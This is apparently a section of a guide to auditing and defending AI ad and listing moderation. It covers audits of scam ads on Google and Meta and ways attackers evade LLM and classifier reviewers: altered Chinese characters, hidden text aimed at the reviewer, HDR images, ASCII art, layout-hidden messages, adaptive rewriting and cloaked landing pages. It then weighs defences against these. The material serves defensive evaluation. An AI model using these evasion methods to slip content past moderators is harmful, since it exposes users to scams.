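The test set should include honest sites that show different pages to different visitors. A shop may have a separate page for phones, display local prices or block automated traffic. The tester should report how often the reviewer rejects such sites and what share of cloaked pages it catches.

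## Checking what gets through on live advertising platforms

In a controlled test, the tester knows which ads break the rules and records every verdict. An outsider checking a live platform can only look for rule-breaking ads among those that ran, because the platform doesn't publish the ads it blocks.

### How an outside audit works

Auditors sample ads from the public archives that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to provide, such as Google's Ads Transparency Center. They screen the sample for likely violations and confirm them. They then report some of the ads to the platform and watch whether those ads, and others like them, keep running.

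Google's ad archive is hard to sample. According to the *Google Policy Paper* from ÖIAT, an Austrian research institute, people can search it by advertiser name or web address but not by keyword or type of product. To find every ad for IQ tests, an auditor would have to know the advertisers already, which is seldom possible with scams. A sample built from known names and addresses isn't random, so its share of bad ads may not hold for the whole platform. The archive also discloses whether an advertiser targeted an ad by age or gender, but not which groups it chose, so an auditor can't tell whether a scam was aimed at pensioners.

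### What AdLens found

Researchers at New York University and Radboud University built a tool called AdLens to audit Google's ads for software, mobile apps and electronics. The sample contained 188,834 ads, or 112,761 after the researchers removed exact duplicates of the text, according to Antipov (2026) in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*. All the ads had run in at least one country in the European Economic Area.

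AdLens works in two stages, much as platforms' own review systems do. A small model first ranks the ads by their similarity to known scam templates. Two larger models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, then classify the suspicious ads independently, and a newer Google model, Gemma 4, decides the cases where they disagree. Tokarz (2026) reports in *Klikasz na własne ryzyko. Sztuczna inteligencja ujawnia skalę oszustw w Google Ads* that the researchers also used text recognition and machine translation, and that people checked selected samples.

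The audit found 238 scareware ads, which frighten people with invented threats such as a virus infection. Another 3,346 made false or unrealistic claims, and 258 hid who was behind them or what they were for. The total of 3,842 is about 2% of the ads collected. Antipov describes the scareware ads as unique, so the researchers may have counted after removing duplicates. If so, the total is 3.4% of the unique ads.

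Spider's Web's *Przepuścił 100 mln fałszywych reklam. Tak Google pomagał oszustom straszyć internautów* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.922 for AdLens. If false alarms and missed deceptive ads were equally common, about 8% of the 3,842 ads it flagged, or 300, would be false alarms, and it would have missed about as many deceptive ads. The proportion of false alarms would be higher if the researchers tested it on a set with a larger share of deceptive ads than the archive, unless the human checks removed the extra errors.

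AdLens may also miss new kinds of scams, since ads that resemble none of the templates might never reach the larger models. Antipov adds that the tool does worse on ads without text and that its text-recognition software can't yet read Cyrillic or Arabic script.

The scareware ads had over 16 million impressions in Europe, and the ads making false claims had about 89.9 million. One ad that promised to locate anyone from their phone number ran for more than two years and had 14.5 million impressions, about 16% of the total for false claims. A Polish ad that told people their phone had caught 178 viruses while they were browsing adult sites had about 1.1 million. A French ad that didn't show who had placed it or what it offered had 1.6 million, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported*. As Menow's *Votre téléphone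 serait infecté ?* stresses, these numbers measure how often the ads appeared, not how many people they deceived.

An audit like this is cheap enough that a platform could run one on its own approved ads. Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that the models ran for less than 12 hours on a processor rented at $1.57 an hour, or under $19 in total, and that a server cost another $96.

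### What happened to the reported ads

The researchers reported some of the ads through Google's public "Report this ad" button. They used an account based in the EU because Google tells EU users, but not American users, what happened to their reports. Elbalad News' *إعلان واحد يخدع الملايين لعامين.. دراسة تكشف الوجه الخفي لإعلانات جوجل* puts the number reported at 24. Google found no violation in 15 of them and removed six. Antipov similarly describes more than 20 reports from ten groups of similar ads, with most of the reports rejected.

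Google also acknowledged that some ads broke its rules, but those ads were still visible a week later. In another case, it told the researchers that it couldn't review a scareware ad, although the ad was publicly visible in the archive and still collecting impressions.

The 15 rejections don't prove that Google made 15 mistakes, since an ad can be deceptive by the researchers' standard without breaking Google's policy. Google's rules forbid ads that imitate system or error messages, so a fake virus warning is a fairly clear violation. An ad for an app that promises to recover photos deleted seven years ago is harder to judge, because someone would have to find out what the app can do. An ad that shows only a "Continue" button might not break any specific rule.

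The researchers also found 42 ads leading to a domain connected with TamperedChef, a campaign that spread data-stealing software disguised as a PDF editor. They reported one, which Google removed, but the other 41 kept running. Tokarz writes that the researchers reported all 42 and Google removed only one, but this conflicts with the other accounts and with the total of 24 reports. The difference matters because in Tokarz's version Google misjudged 41 complaints, while in the other accounts it removed the one reported ad without looking for the rest.

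Google may not have been following up on other warning signs either. Spider's Web reports that 34 of the 147 apps promoted by the suspicious ads had disappeared from the app stores while their ads were still active. An app can disappear for innocent reasons, but an ad should be reviewed again if nobody can install the app it promotes.

Roongta said the team had tried repeatedly to reach Google's trust and safety staff about blocking whole domains but received no response. He also said blocking them wouldn't be simple, because these advertisers often change the domains that host their content.

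### What Google's 99% includes

Google reported that it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion in 2024, and that 602 million of the 2025 ads had violations closely associated with scams, according to WTOP News' *AI is a gold mine for spammers and scammers* (2026). Google also claims it caught over 99% of the ads that broke its policies before anyone saw them.

Reports of that claim differ on what caught the ads. WTOP News credits Gemini, while MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*, which cites Google's blog post, says only that Google stopped more than 99% of violating ads before they ran. If the figure covers the whole system, it includes ads that Google stopped with simpler tools, such as lists of banned domains, and doesn't measure how well Gemini reviews ads.

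Whichever tool did the work, Google can count only the violations it has recognised. Call the violating ads it caught before they ran *B*, those it found later *A*, and those it never recognised *U*. The share that Google can calculate is:

*B* ÷ (*B* + *A*)

The share of all violating ads that it caught in time is:

*B* ÷ (*B* + *A* + *U*)

If the 8.3 billion ads are *B* + *A*, a 99% rate means that Google caught about 8.2 billion before they ran (*B*) and 83 million afterwards (*A*). If it never recognised another billion (*U*), its true rate was about 88%. The phone-tracking ad belongs in *U* as long as Google considers it acceptable, however many people see it.

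Repeated submissions can also push the percentage up. If a scammer submits 100 versions of an ad and Google blocks all but one, Google has blocked 99% of them, but the scam still runs. Neither the 99% nor the rise from 5.1 billion to 8.3 billion shows whether fewer scams are reaching the public, because scammers may be submitting more ads.

The AdLens results are consistent with Google's claim because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose advertisers submit 200,000 violating ads and Google blocks 198,000, or 99%. If 98,000 compliant ads also run, the archive contains 100,000 ads, of which 2,000, or 2%, are violations. An outsider who finds that 2% can't calculate the share of violating ads that Google blocked, because the archive doesn't include blocked ads.

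A share of ads also differs from a share of ad views. VAB, a trade group that promotes television advertising, argues that Google hasn't reported how long scam ads were live or how many people viewed them, according to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026). VAB has an interest in making Google look unsafe, but it is right to ask for those numbers, because one ad that runs for two years can do more harm than thousands that run for an hour.

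Google also cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80%, WTOP News reports. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of incorrect suspensions before and after. Google could have judged advertisers more accurately, or it could have achieved the cut partly by suspending fewer doubtful advertisers, which would let more scammers through.

### Scam ads on Meta and the 95% threshold

The security software company Gen Digital audited a much larger sample of Meta ads. According to TechRadar's *Nearly one in three Meta ads reportedly point to a scam*, the company examined 14.57 million ads from the EU and the UK over 23 days and linked 30.99% of them to scams, phishing or malware.

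The scam ads made up almost a third of Meta's ads but only 2.8% of impressions (304 million of 10.76 billion). Each scam ad averaged about 67 impressions, compared with about 1,040 for each of the others. Meta may have removed many scam ads quickly or shown them less often, or the scammers may have spread small budgets over huge numbers of near-copies. The ten largest scam advertisers ran 2.53 million ads.

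Internal documents can show the reasons for decisions that an archive can't explain. In *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraud ads, documents show* (2025), Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud. When the certainty was lower but the systems still flagged an advertiser as a likely scammer, Meta charged it higher prices to discourage it from advertising. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents presented a "selective view" that distorted the company's approach, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

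Suppose Meta's systems accurately estimate that 1,000 advertisers each have an 80% chance of being scammers. The rule would ban none of the 800 scammers in the group. Banning all 1,000 advertisers would stop the scammers but also shut out 200 honest businesses. The higher price is a compromise that should reduce how often the scammers' ads appear, though Meta also earns more from each ad that still runs.

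The 95% threshold applied to banning advertisers, and Meta could still block a single ad without banning the account. But the rule limits how much a better model can help. If a new model correctly raises the estimated probability that an advertiser is a scammer from 60% to 90%, the scammer still keeps the account even though detection has improved.

### Working out why an ad got through

A violating ad may be running because someone deliberately evaded review, because the platform set a lenient threshold, because its strongest model never reviewed the ad, or because follow-up after a warning was weak. Each cause needs a different fix, and an archive search alone rarely shows which one applies.

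Most of the AdLens examples described in press reports look undisguised. An ad that warns of 178 viruses in plain words doesn't depend on odd spelling or a hidden message, so its text would count towards the direct miss rate in a controlled test. But an auditor can't tell from the ad whether its landing page was cloaked.

Identifying deliberate evasion usually requires following the ad and examining what happens next. The security company Netskope did this with fake virus warnings that scammers promoted through Google Ads. Origo's *Ezt a Google-hirdetést jobb elkerülni* (2026) reports that the malicious code started only when the visitor moved the mouse, which can hide it from automated scanners. The code arrived encrypted and assembled itself in the browser's memory. Netskope linked more than 250 Google Ads campaign numbers to the operation and recorded clicks at 619 organisations in two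 weeks. Google said it was investigating and would act against accounts that broke its rules.

A platform's threshold is almost impossible to identify from outside because the platform keeps its scores private. An auditor could submit a series of increasingly suspicious ads and see where the rejections begin, but any that passed would appear to real people. The evidence for Meta's threshold came from leaked documents. Auditors can't infer Google's thresholds from the AdLens results.

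Antipov calls it a paradox that Google's own models could detect what its ad review had passed. One possible explanation is that an early stage cleared the ads that AdLens found, so no large model reviewed them. Or a large model may have reviewed them under a narrower policy or a more lenient threshold than AdLens uses. AdLens can tolerate some false alarms because it doesn't block anyone's ads. The phone-tracking ad was first reviewed in 2024 or earlier, so its approval is weak evidence of how Google reviews new ads today. However, no later check took the ad down.

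Only the platform's logs can show why an ad got through. For each ad that an audit finds, an operator can look up which models reviewed it, what they received, what they returned and what the system did with the answer. If the strong model was never called, the operator should change which ads are sent to it. If the model returned a high score and the ad ran anyway, the operator should check the threshold.

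Outsiders can identify weak follow-up better than any other cause, because they can file a report and watch what happens. The 41 remaining TamperedChef ads are good evidence of weak follow-up, whatever let them through originally. But the auditor can't tell whether Google failed to search for related ads or found them and chose not to act.

Follow-up on a reported scam can fail for more than a year. Tsai (2026), in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*, quotes Hussein Saleh, who reported a group of fake apps to Apple in July 2025. Apple had approved similar apps as harmless tools, such as a shop ledger, but once opened they posed as Meta's advertising software and took over the user's logged-in Facebook session. By Saleh's account, Apple removed the apps he had reported one at a time and closed his report as out of scope. Sixteen months later he found 19 new ones, and Apple was selling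 them the top ad position in its search results. The disguise explains how such apps could first pass review, but Apple had received samples and recordings of the scheme before Saleh found the new ones.

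## Choosing defences and judging what they achieve

Once an operator knows why a bad ad got through, they still have to choose a defence, and most defences address only one kind of evasion. For example, a table of look-alike letters can't detect a landing page that changes after approval. Researchers have measured some defences carefully and others hardly at all. Even good results usually come from tests against a fixed set of attacks, so they may not hold when attackers change their methods.

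### Preparing the text

Normalisation requires the fewest resources of any defence, although it occasionally blocks legitimate content. Attackers respond with written forms that the substitution table doesn't cover, and Chinese has a great many of them.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters Chinese characters by splitting some into their visible parts, like writing "w" as "vv", and replacing parts of others with similar-looking symbols from other scripts, such as Japanese. Two annotators, shown the altered characters one at a time, named the original 99% of the time.

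The researchers gave the original and altered texts to 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The changes raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false block rate by 4.7, so a defence against odd characters should reduce both.

Two tested remedies need no lookup table. One adds a warning to the prompt that the text might contain deliberately altered characters, and the other turns the text into an image. The results table covers 157 texts and shows how many of a model's correct decisions stayed correct after the characters changed.

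| What the model received | Split characters | Foreign look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text, with a warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image, with a warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The warning added between 1.0 and 1.5 points. For text, even that may overstate the benefit, because accuracy on the original texts fell from 65.1% to 64.4%, leaving fewer correct decisions for evasion to overturn. Accuracy on split characters rose by only 0.3 points.

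Giving the models images helped with foreign look-alikes but hurt with split characters, though the comparison is rough because only 10 of the 12 models accept images. An operator could run both the text and image versions and send cases where they disagree to a person, but would pay for two reviews. Blocking anything that looks odd would be cheaper, but Wang and colleagues advise against it because dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are not harmful in themselves.

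### Removing what people can't see

Text hidden in a web page can contain instructions to the reviewer or harmless filler. An operator can remove it by working out what the page displays and discarding the rest.

For code, Cloudflare recommends the equivalent step of deleting comments before review. It calls this "trivial but highly effective" but reports no test with and without the step. It also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones, in case harmless-sounding names influence the model. When a file is too long, it advises sending the working code ahead of standard libraries. This ordering matters most, because burying malicious code in ordinary library code worked better in Cloudflare's experiment than adding notices to the reviewer. For an ad's landing page, the same idea would mean sending the offer, price and payment terms before the legal notices.

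The filter has to judge a page by how it looks, because a scammer can avoid the usual code for hiding text and instead print a passage in pale grey at the foot of the page. Honest sites also hide text, such as menus and descriptions for blind visitors, so hidden text alone is not a reason to block a page. Converting the page to plain text is risky because it keeps the hidden passage but removes the signs that someone hid it.

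### Showing the model the rendered page

A screenshot gives a vision model the text in the order and position that people see. This counters hidden passages, reordered letters and some layout tricks. It costs more than processing the text directly, and the model may misread small or unusual lettering.

The screenshot also has to match what the customer's device would show. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes an attack that uses high dynamic range (HDR), a format in which an image file holds an ordinary picture plus extra data for brighter screens. The researchers made files that were harmless in the ordinary version but sexual in the HDR version. None of the moderation services they tested, including OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's, detected sexual content, and their verdicts matched the harmless version. A better model wouldn't help if it received the same version. The operator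 has to decode the file as an HDR phone would, or remove the extra data before publishing it.

*Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) examines words drawn with hundreds of small, harmless characters. A model that reads the characters may miss the word they form, and shrinking the image can make the overall shape easier to detect. Detection depends on the resolution, so checking a screenshot at only one size is a weak defence. The study offers no remedy, but an operator could test two or three sizes and count the extra false blocks.

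A screenshot should supplement the text rather than replace it, because vision models and image classifiers also have their own failures. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three commercial image-moderation services with seven simple changes to pictures, none designed for a particular model, and concluded that such changes can break them.

### Defences against messages in the layout

The layout attack by Yang and colleagues, which makes scattered harmful words stand out within a harmless review, is a hard case for all of these measures. Their paper discusses several defences but gives no detection rate for a system that uses any of them.

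Some platforms strip colour and bold type from text before review. This does little good if the published post keeps the formatting, because readers can still use it to find the hidden message, while the model has even less information. Stripping the formatting from the published post would remove that cue for readers, but honest users would lose the formatting too, and attackers could still mark the message with capital letters.

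Changing the threshold gave only limited protection, and large changes caused many errors on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues write that lowering the threshold increases evasion, but this is probably a slip, because lowering it should reduce evasion in services that flag high scores.

They expect that operators could train older classifiers on examples of the attack, and they consider warnings in the prompt too sensitive to wording. They conclude that an effective defence needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't have. This may be too pessimistic, because any operator can write a program that collects the highlighted, bold or capitalised words and submits them for review as a separate text. Nobody has published a test of this defence against the attack, and an attacker could counter it by also emphasising some harmless words.

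Yang and colleagues had not warned the companies when they submitted their paper, and planned to do so after it was accepted. An operator that relies on one of the thirteen systems should therefore run its own test before assuming that the supplier has fixed the problem.

### Separating the policy and restricting the output

An LLM reviewer should receive the policy in a part of the input that submitters can't write to, with the content clearly marked as material to judge. This takes almost no extra work and makes it harder for submitters to pass off text in an ad as a rule. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will judge the right passage, as Kanwat's test of gpt-oss-safeguard showed.

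Restricting the output to a few permitted verdicts helps prevent unreadable answers like those in Cloudflare's test. If the software around the model can't read a verdict, it should hold the item rather than publish it. Attackers can still fill the queue of held items by submitting content that produces unreadable answers, so the operator needs to limit how many items each account can add to it.

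Cloudflare also recommends asking narrow questions, such as whether a script is a phishing page, rather than a general question about abuse. It says narrow questions give more reliable results but publishes no comparison. Each extra question adds to the cost and may add false blocks, so an operator should test them one at a time.

### Training on attacks and switching off weak components

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training so that it learns to classify them correctly. Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared two forms of it with a third defence, which switched off the two attention heads that their attack exploited most. The first form added one altered text to the training data for every three ordinary texts. The second, the fast gradient method (FGM), shifted the numbers that represent each text in the direction that most increased the model's error.

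They tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two collections. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements that a language model generated about minority groups. The table shows accuracy on texts that had fooled the original classifiers, which classified almost none of them correctly.

| Classifier and collection | Two heads off | FGM | Altered texts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
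| BERT, Jigsaw | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73% | 69% | 59% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29% | 35% | 45% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 30% | 39% | 59% |

FGM was unstable on Jigsaw. The table gives its best round of training, and one round later RoBERTa's score had fallen from 69% to 12%. Training on altered texts did almost no harm on ToxiGen but lowered accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments from about 95% to 89% for BERT and from 94% to 84% for RoBERTa. Only 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so a classifier that passed everything would have scored 92%.

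Switching off heads seems the best choice for Jigsaw, since it requires no retraining and lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by less than 0.6 points. But these accuracy figures don't separate evasion, where the attack made classifiers pass toxic texts, from the opposite error, where it made them flag permitted ones.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different shares of toxic text, which makes it possible to separate the two errors. If a share *p* of the texts is toxic, and accuracy changes by *T* on toxic texts and by *N* on permitted ones, then:

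overall change = *pT* + (1 − *p*)*N*

For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, switching off the heads raised accuracy on altered texts by 87.06 points when 10% of the texts were toxic and by 9.90 points when 90% were. Solving the two equations gives a gain of about 97 points on permitted texts and almost nothing on toxic ones. The next table gives the same estimates for all four classifiers. These estimates also closely fit the results at intermediate shares of toxic texts.

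| Classifier and collection | Altered toxic texts now caught | Altered permitted texts now passed | Change in misses on ordinary text | Change in false blocks on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | about 0% | 74% | +21 points | −1 point |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | about 0% | 97% | +41 points | −3 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14% | 34% | +2 points | −1 point |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 40% | 26% | −1 point | +3 points |

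On Jigsaw, then, switching off the heads did nothing against evasion. It made the classifiers pass more text of every kind, which corrected the false blocks but greatly increased the misses. The extra misses hardly affect overall accuracy because so few of the comments were toxic. The method looks useful against evasion only for the RoBERTa classifier for ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga publish no similar breakdown for the two kinds of training, so the high accuracies on Jigsaw may hide the same problem with that training too.

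Switching off one head in Llama Guard 2 still left its accuracy on altered texts at only 40.6%. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how this affected the model's performance on ordinary text, so the abstract's 0.6-point limit on the loss doesn't apply to it. They also don't report attacking any classifier again after switching off its heads. An attacker with the model's weights could repeat the search and exploit other heads.

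The gains also varied with the group a text was about. With two attention heads turned off, BERT's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments rose by 50 points for comments about Black people, 58 for those about white people and 90 for those about Hindus, though the figure for Hindus is based on fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, accuracy rose by 41 to 43 points for texts about Native Americans, but by as little as 10 for texts about Chinese people.

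Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe these gaps as evidence of unfairness inside the classifiers, but the gaps on Jigsaw may have a simpler explanation. If the method restores only permitted comments, a group will show a smaller gain when more of the altered comments about it were toxic. An operator should therefore compare misses and false blocks separately for each group, with enough examples in each to trust the result.

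### Why training on old evasions falls behind

Suppose sellers use five methods of disguise equally often, and each gets 80% of listings past the reviewer. The operator collects examples of one method and retrains the reviewer until only 20% of listings using that method pass. If the sellers carry on as before, the overall pass rate drops from 80% to 68%. If they notice and switch to the other four methods, it goes back to 80%.

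The retrained reviewer has learned from the examples it received, and attackers can use its new verdicts to look for wording that evades it. In Jian and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on ordinary moderation decisions had uneven effects even on Qwen3-4B, the model it helped most. Evasion fell from 98.6% to 79.0% for pornography but rose from 83.5% to 86.9% for ads that divert customers to outside contacts. These differences are probably not due to chance alone, because the rates typically varied by less than a point when the researchers repeated part of the main experiment three times.

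Training on known evasions is still worthwhile, because many sellers copy old methods. But the operator should leave at least one whole class of disguise out of the training data and use it for testing. If the reviewer improves only on the classes it was trained on, it has learned to recognise those disguises rather than to apply the policy. The operator should also let the attack program adapt to the retrained model, since replaying the old texts only measures performance against attackers who don't change their methods.

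### A second reviewer

A second model can catch some of what the first one misses. If two models each missed 10% of violating listings and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. But if the second missed half of the listings that the first missed, 5% would get past both.

Review models share some mistakes. In the transfer test by Jian and colleagues, about half of the rewrites tuned against one model also got past another with their message intact. The rest did not, so adding a second model would help. But on a platform that uses both, attackers see the combined verdict and will tune their listings against the pair, a case Jian and colleagues did not test.

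A second reviewer may share fewer of the first's mistakes if it is a different kind of model rather than another general-purpose LLM. Attacks that Furniturewala and Zubiaga built against BERT and RoBERTa on ToxiGen reversed only 8% to 15% of Llama Guard 2's correct verdicts overall, but 31% to 42% of those on toxic texts, which are the ones that matter for evasion. The best second reviewer is the one that catches the most violations the first misses, even if another scores better on its own.

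If either model can block a listing, the second model adds its own false blocks. Having people review the listings on which the models disagree avoids most of these but costs more. Jian and colleagues paid professional moderators about 2.45 yuan (roughly 35 US cents) for each text they labelled, at around 100 texts a day. Those labels included the text's plain meaning and the method of disguise, so a simple yes-or-no decision should be quicker.

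### Facts that are harder to disguise

Rewording a listing doesn't change the phone number a buyer has to call or the account that receives the money, so exact-match rules for these details still work if the platform follows any redirects. The platform should also search existing ads as soon as it adds a detail to the list, which would have been the obvious response to the TamperedChef ads.

Account and payment history can connect listings whose text has nothing in common. A new seller who shares a bank card with a banned one deserves a closer look, even if the wording of the listing seems innocent. The main drawback is for honest newcomers, who have no history to count in their favour. Scammers may respond by buying or stealing established accounts, so a sudden change in what an account sells should also prompt a review.

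Limits on resubmission work best against attacks that learn from many verdicts, such as Jian and colleagues' rewriting program. A limit of five rejected versions a day would slow that program considerably but do almost nothing against Yang and colleagues' layout attack, which usually succeeds on the first try. The limit should also count near-copies from different accounts, or attackers will spread their attempts across accounts. It should still allow honest sellers a few tries to correct a mistake, and a person should be able to reset the count.

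### Visiting pages and checking again

To get past cloaking, the platform has to visit landing pages the way customers do, using ordinary phones and home or mobile connections, arriving through the ad, and clicking where a customer would. These visits cost far more than standard crawling, so the platform may have to reserve them for new advertisers and risky products.

A few visits may not be enough. In the 1Campaign example, 0.6% of visitors got through. If each of the platform's visits independently had that chance, it would need about 115 visits for an even chance of receiving the real page. Visits that closely resemble those of the intended victims should get through more often. Once scammers identify the platform's test phones or connections, they can block those too, so the platform has to keep changing them.

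Review after publication catches pages that scammers replace once an ad has been approved. The checks should happen at unpredictable times, because a scammer who knows they fall on the first and seventh days can restore the harmless page for those days. User complaints, a new redirect or a jump in impressions should also trigger a check. Some customers will still see the scam before it is checked, and a well-cloaked page can pass the second review as it did the first.

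### What to tell rejected advertisers

A seller whose listing for a joint cream is rejected for "policy reasons" can't tell whether to change the photograph, remove a medical claim or appeal. Giving a detailed reason helps the seller decide, but it also helps a scammer work out what to change. How much it helps scammers is unknown, because Jian and colleagues didn't run their attack without the reviewer's reasons.

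Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which include social networks and marketplaces, to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions imposed because content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. These restrictions include removing content, reducing its visibility, and suspending payments or accounts. The statement is due by the date the restriction takes effect. The article doesn't specifically mention ads that a platform rejects before they run, so an operator should take legal advice on whether a refusal counts as a restriction of visibility.

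The statement must cover:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including whether it followed a user's notice or the platform's own investigation
- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term involved, and why the content conflicts with it
- how the user can seek redress, including through an internal complaint, out-of-court settlement or the courts, where these are available

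The platform's explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances and must allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. The duty to explain applies only when the platform has the user's electronic contact details. It doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform need not give a spammer who posts thousands of fake offers information that could help them evade detection. It also doesn't apply when the platform acts on certain official orders to remove illegal content.

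None of the items in this list requires the platform to disclose a score, the reviewer's prompt or the model's full reasoning. For the joint cream, the platform could write that the picture and caption together imply that the cream treats arthritis, name the rule against unproven medical claims, say that it used automation and link to the appeal form. The seller could then correct the listing or appeal. A scammer would learn which claim caused the rejection, but not how close the listing came to passing.

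Hiding the score is sensible, but Boucher and colleagues' results suggest it is a weak defence against someone who can keep trying. Giving clear reasons and limiting repeated attempts would protect honest sellers better than giving vague reasons and allowing unlimited attempts.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a marketplace receives a million listings a month, of which 10,000 break its rules. Sellers have disguised 2,000 of those 10,000. The marketplace uses one LLM reviewer. It could either make the reviewer's threshold stricter or add a second reviewer and let people decide whenever the two disagree, which would happen for 2% of listings.

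The team tests all three arrangements on the same fresh items. The disguised items come from an adaptive attack with five tries per listing, and people have confirmed that buyers would still understand them. The rates and prices here are invented for illustration.

| | Current reviewer | Stricter threshold | Second reviewer and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, undisguised | 10% | 6% | 5% |
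| Miss rate, disguised | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| False block rate | 0.5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Misses per month | 2,000 | 1,580 | 1,300 |
| False blocks per month | 4,950 | 19,800 | 5,940 |
| Cost of review per month | $1,000 | $1,000 | $12,000 |

The last figure consists of $2,000 for the two models and $10,000 for people to decide 20,000 cases at 50 cents each.

To compare the options, the marketplace has to put a dollar value on each kind of error. Suppose a false block costs $4 in lost sales and appeals. The stricter threshold prevents 420 misses but adds 14,850 false blocks, at a cost of about $141 per miss prevented. The second reviewer prevents 700 misses but adds $11,000 in review costs and $3,960 in costs from false blocks, or about $21 per miss prevented.

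The team estimates that an average missed listing costs buyers and the marketplace $40, so the second reviewer is worth adding but the stricter threshold is not. For listings that could injure someone, such as fake medicines, a miss might cost thousands of dollars, so the marketplace should use both.

Before approving the release, the team needs to check error rates for separate groups of listings as well as the averages. It finds that the new arrangement blocks 3% of permitted listings written partly in Arabic, five times the overall rate, and decides that people will confirm every proposed block in that group until the rate falls. It also checks that it has enough reviewers. If each reviewer makes 400 simple decisions a day, 20,000 cases a month take 50 person-days, the work of between two and three full-time people.

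The marketplace releases the change on 2 November 2026 for a tenth of listings, chosen at random, and compares them with the rest. It decides in advance to switch the change off if false blocks rise above 0.9%. Above that rate, the new arrangement would cost more overall than the old one, even if it caught as many violations as it did in the test.

Misses are harder to monitor. If the arrangement covered every listing and performed as it did in the test, a random sample of 5,000 published listings would contain only six or seven violations on average, and the count could easily be three or eleven by chance. The team therefore checks extra listings from new accounts, sellers with several rejections and sellers whom buyers have reported. It keeps these results separate from the random sample because including them would exaggerate the overall miss rate.

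On 30 November the team runs the adaptive attack again, against the live system and with at least one method of disguise not used in the first test. If the results hold up, the team extends the change to all listings. The next full test is due on 1 February 2027, and then every three months. The team also runs an extra test whenever the supplier updates a model or the marketplace changes its prompt or policy.

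These dates matter because sellers will adapt. If half of the violating listings were disguised instead of a fifth, and the two miss rates stayed the same, the new arrangement would miss 2,500 a month. That is more than the old reviewer misses today, although the old reviewer would miss 3,500 if half were disguised.
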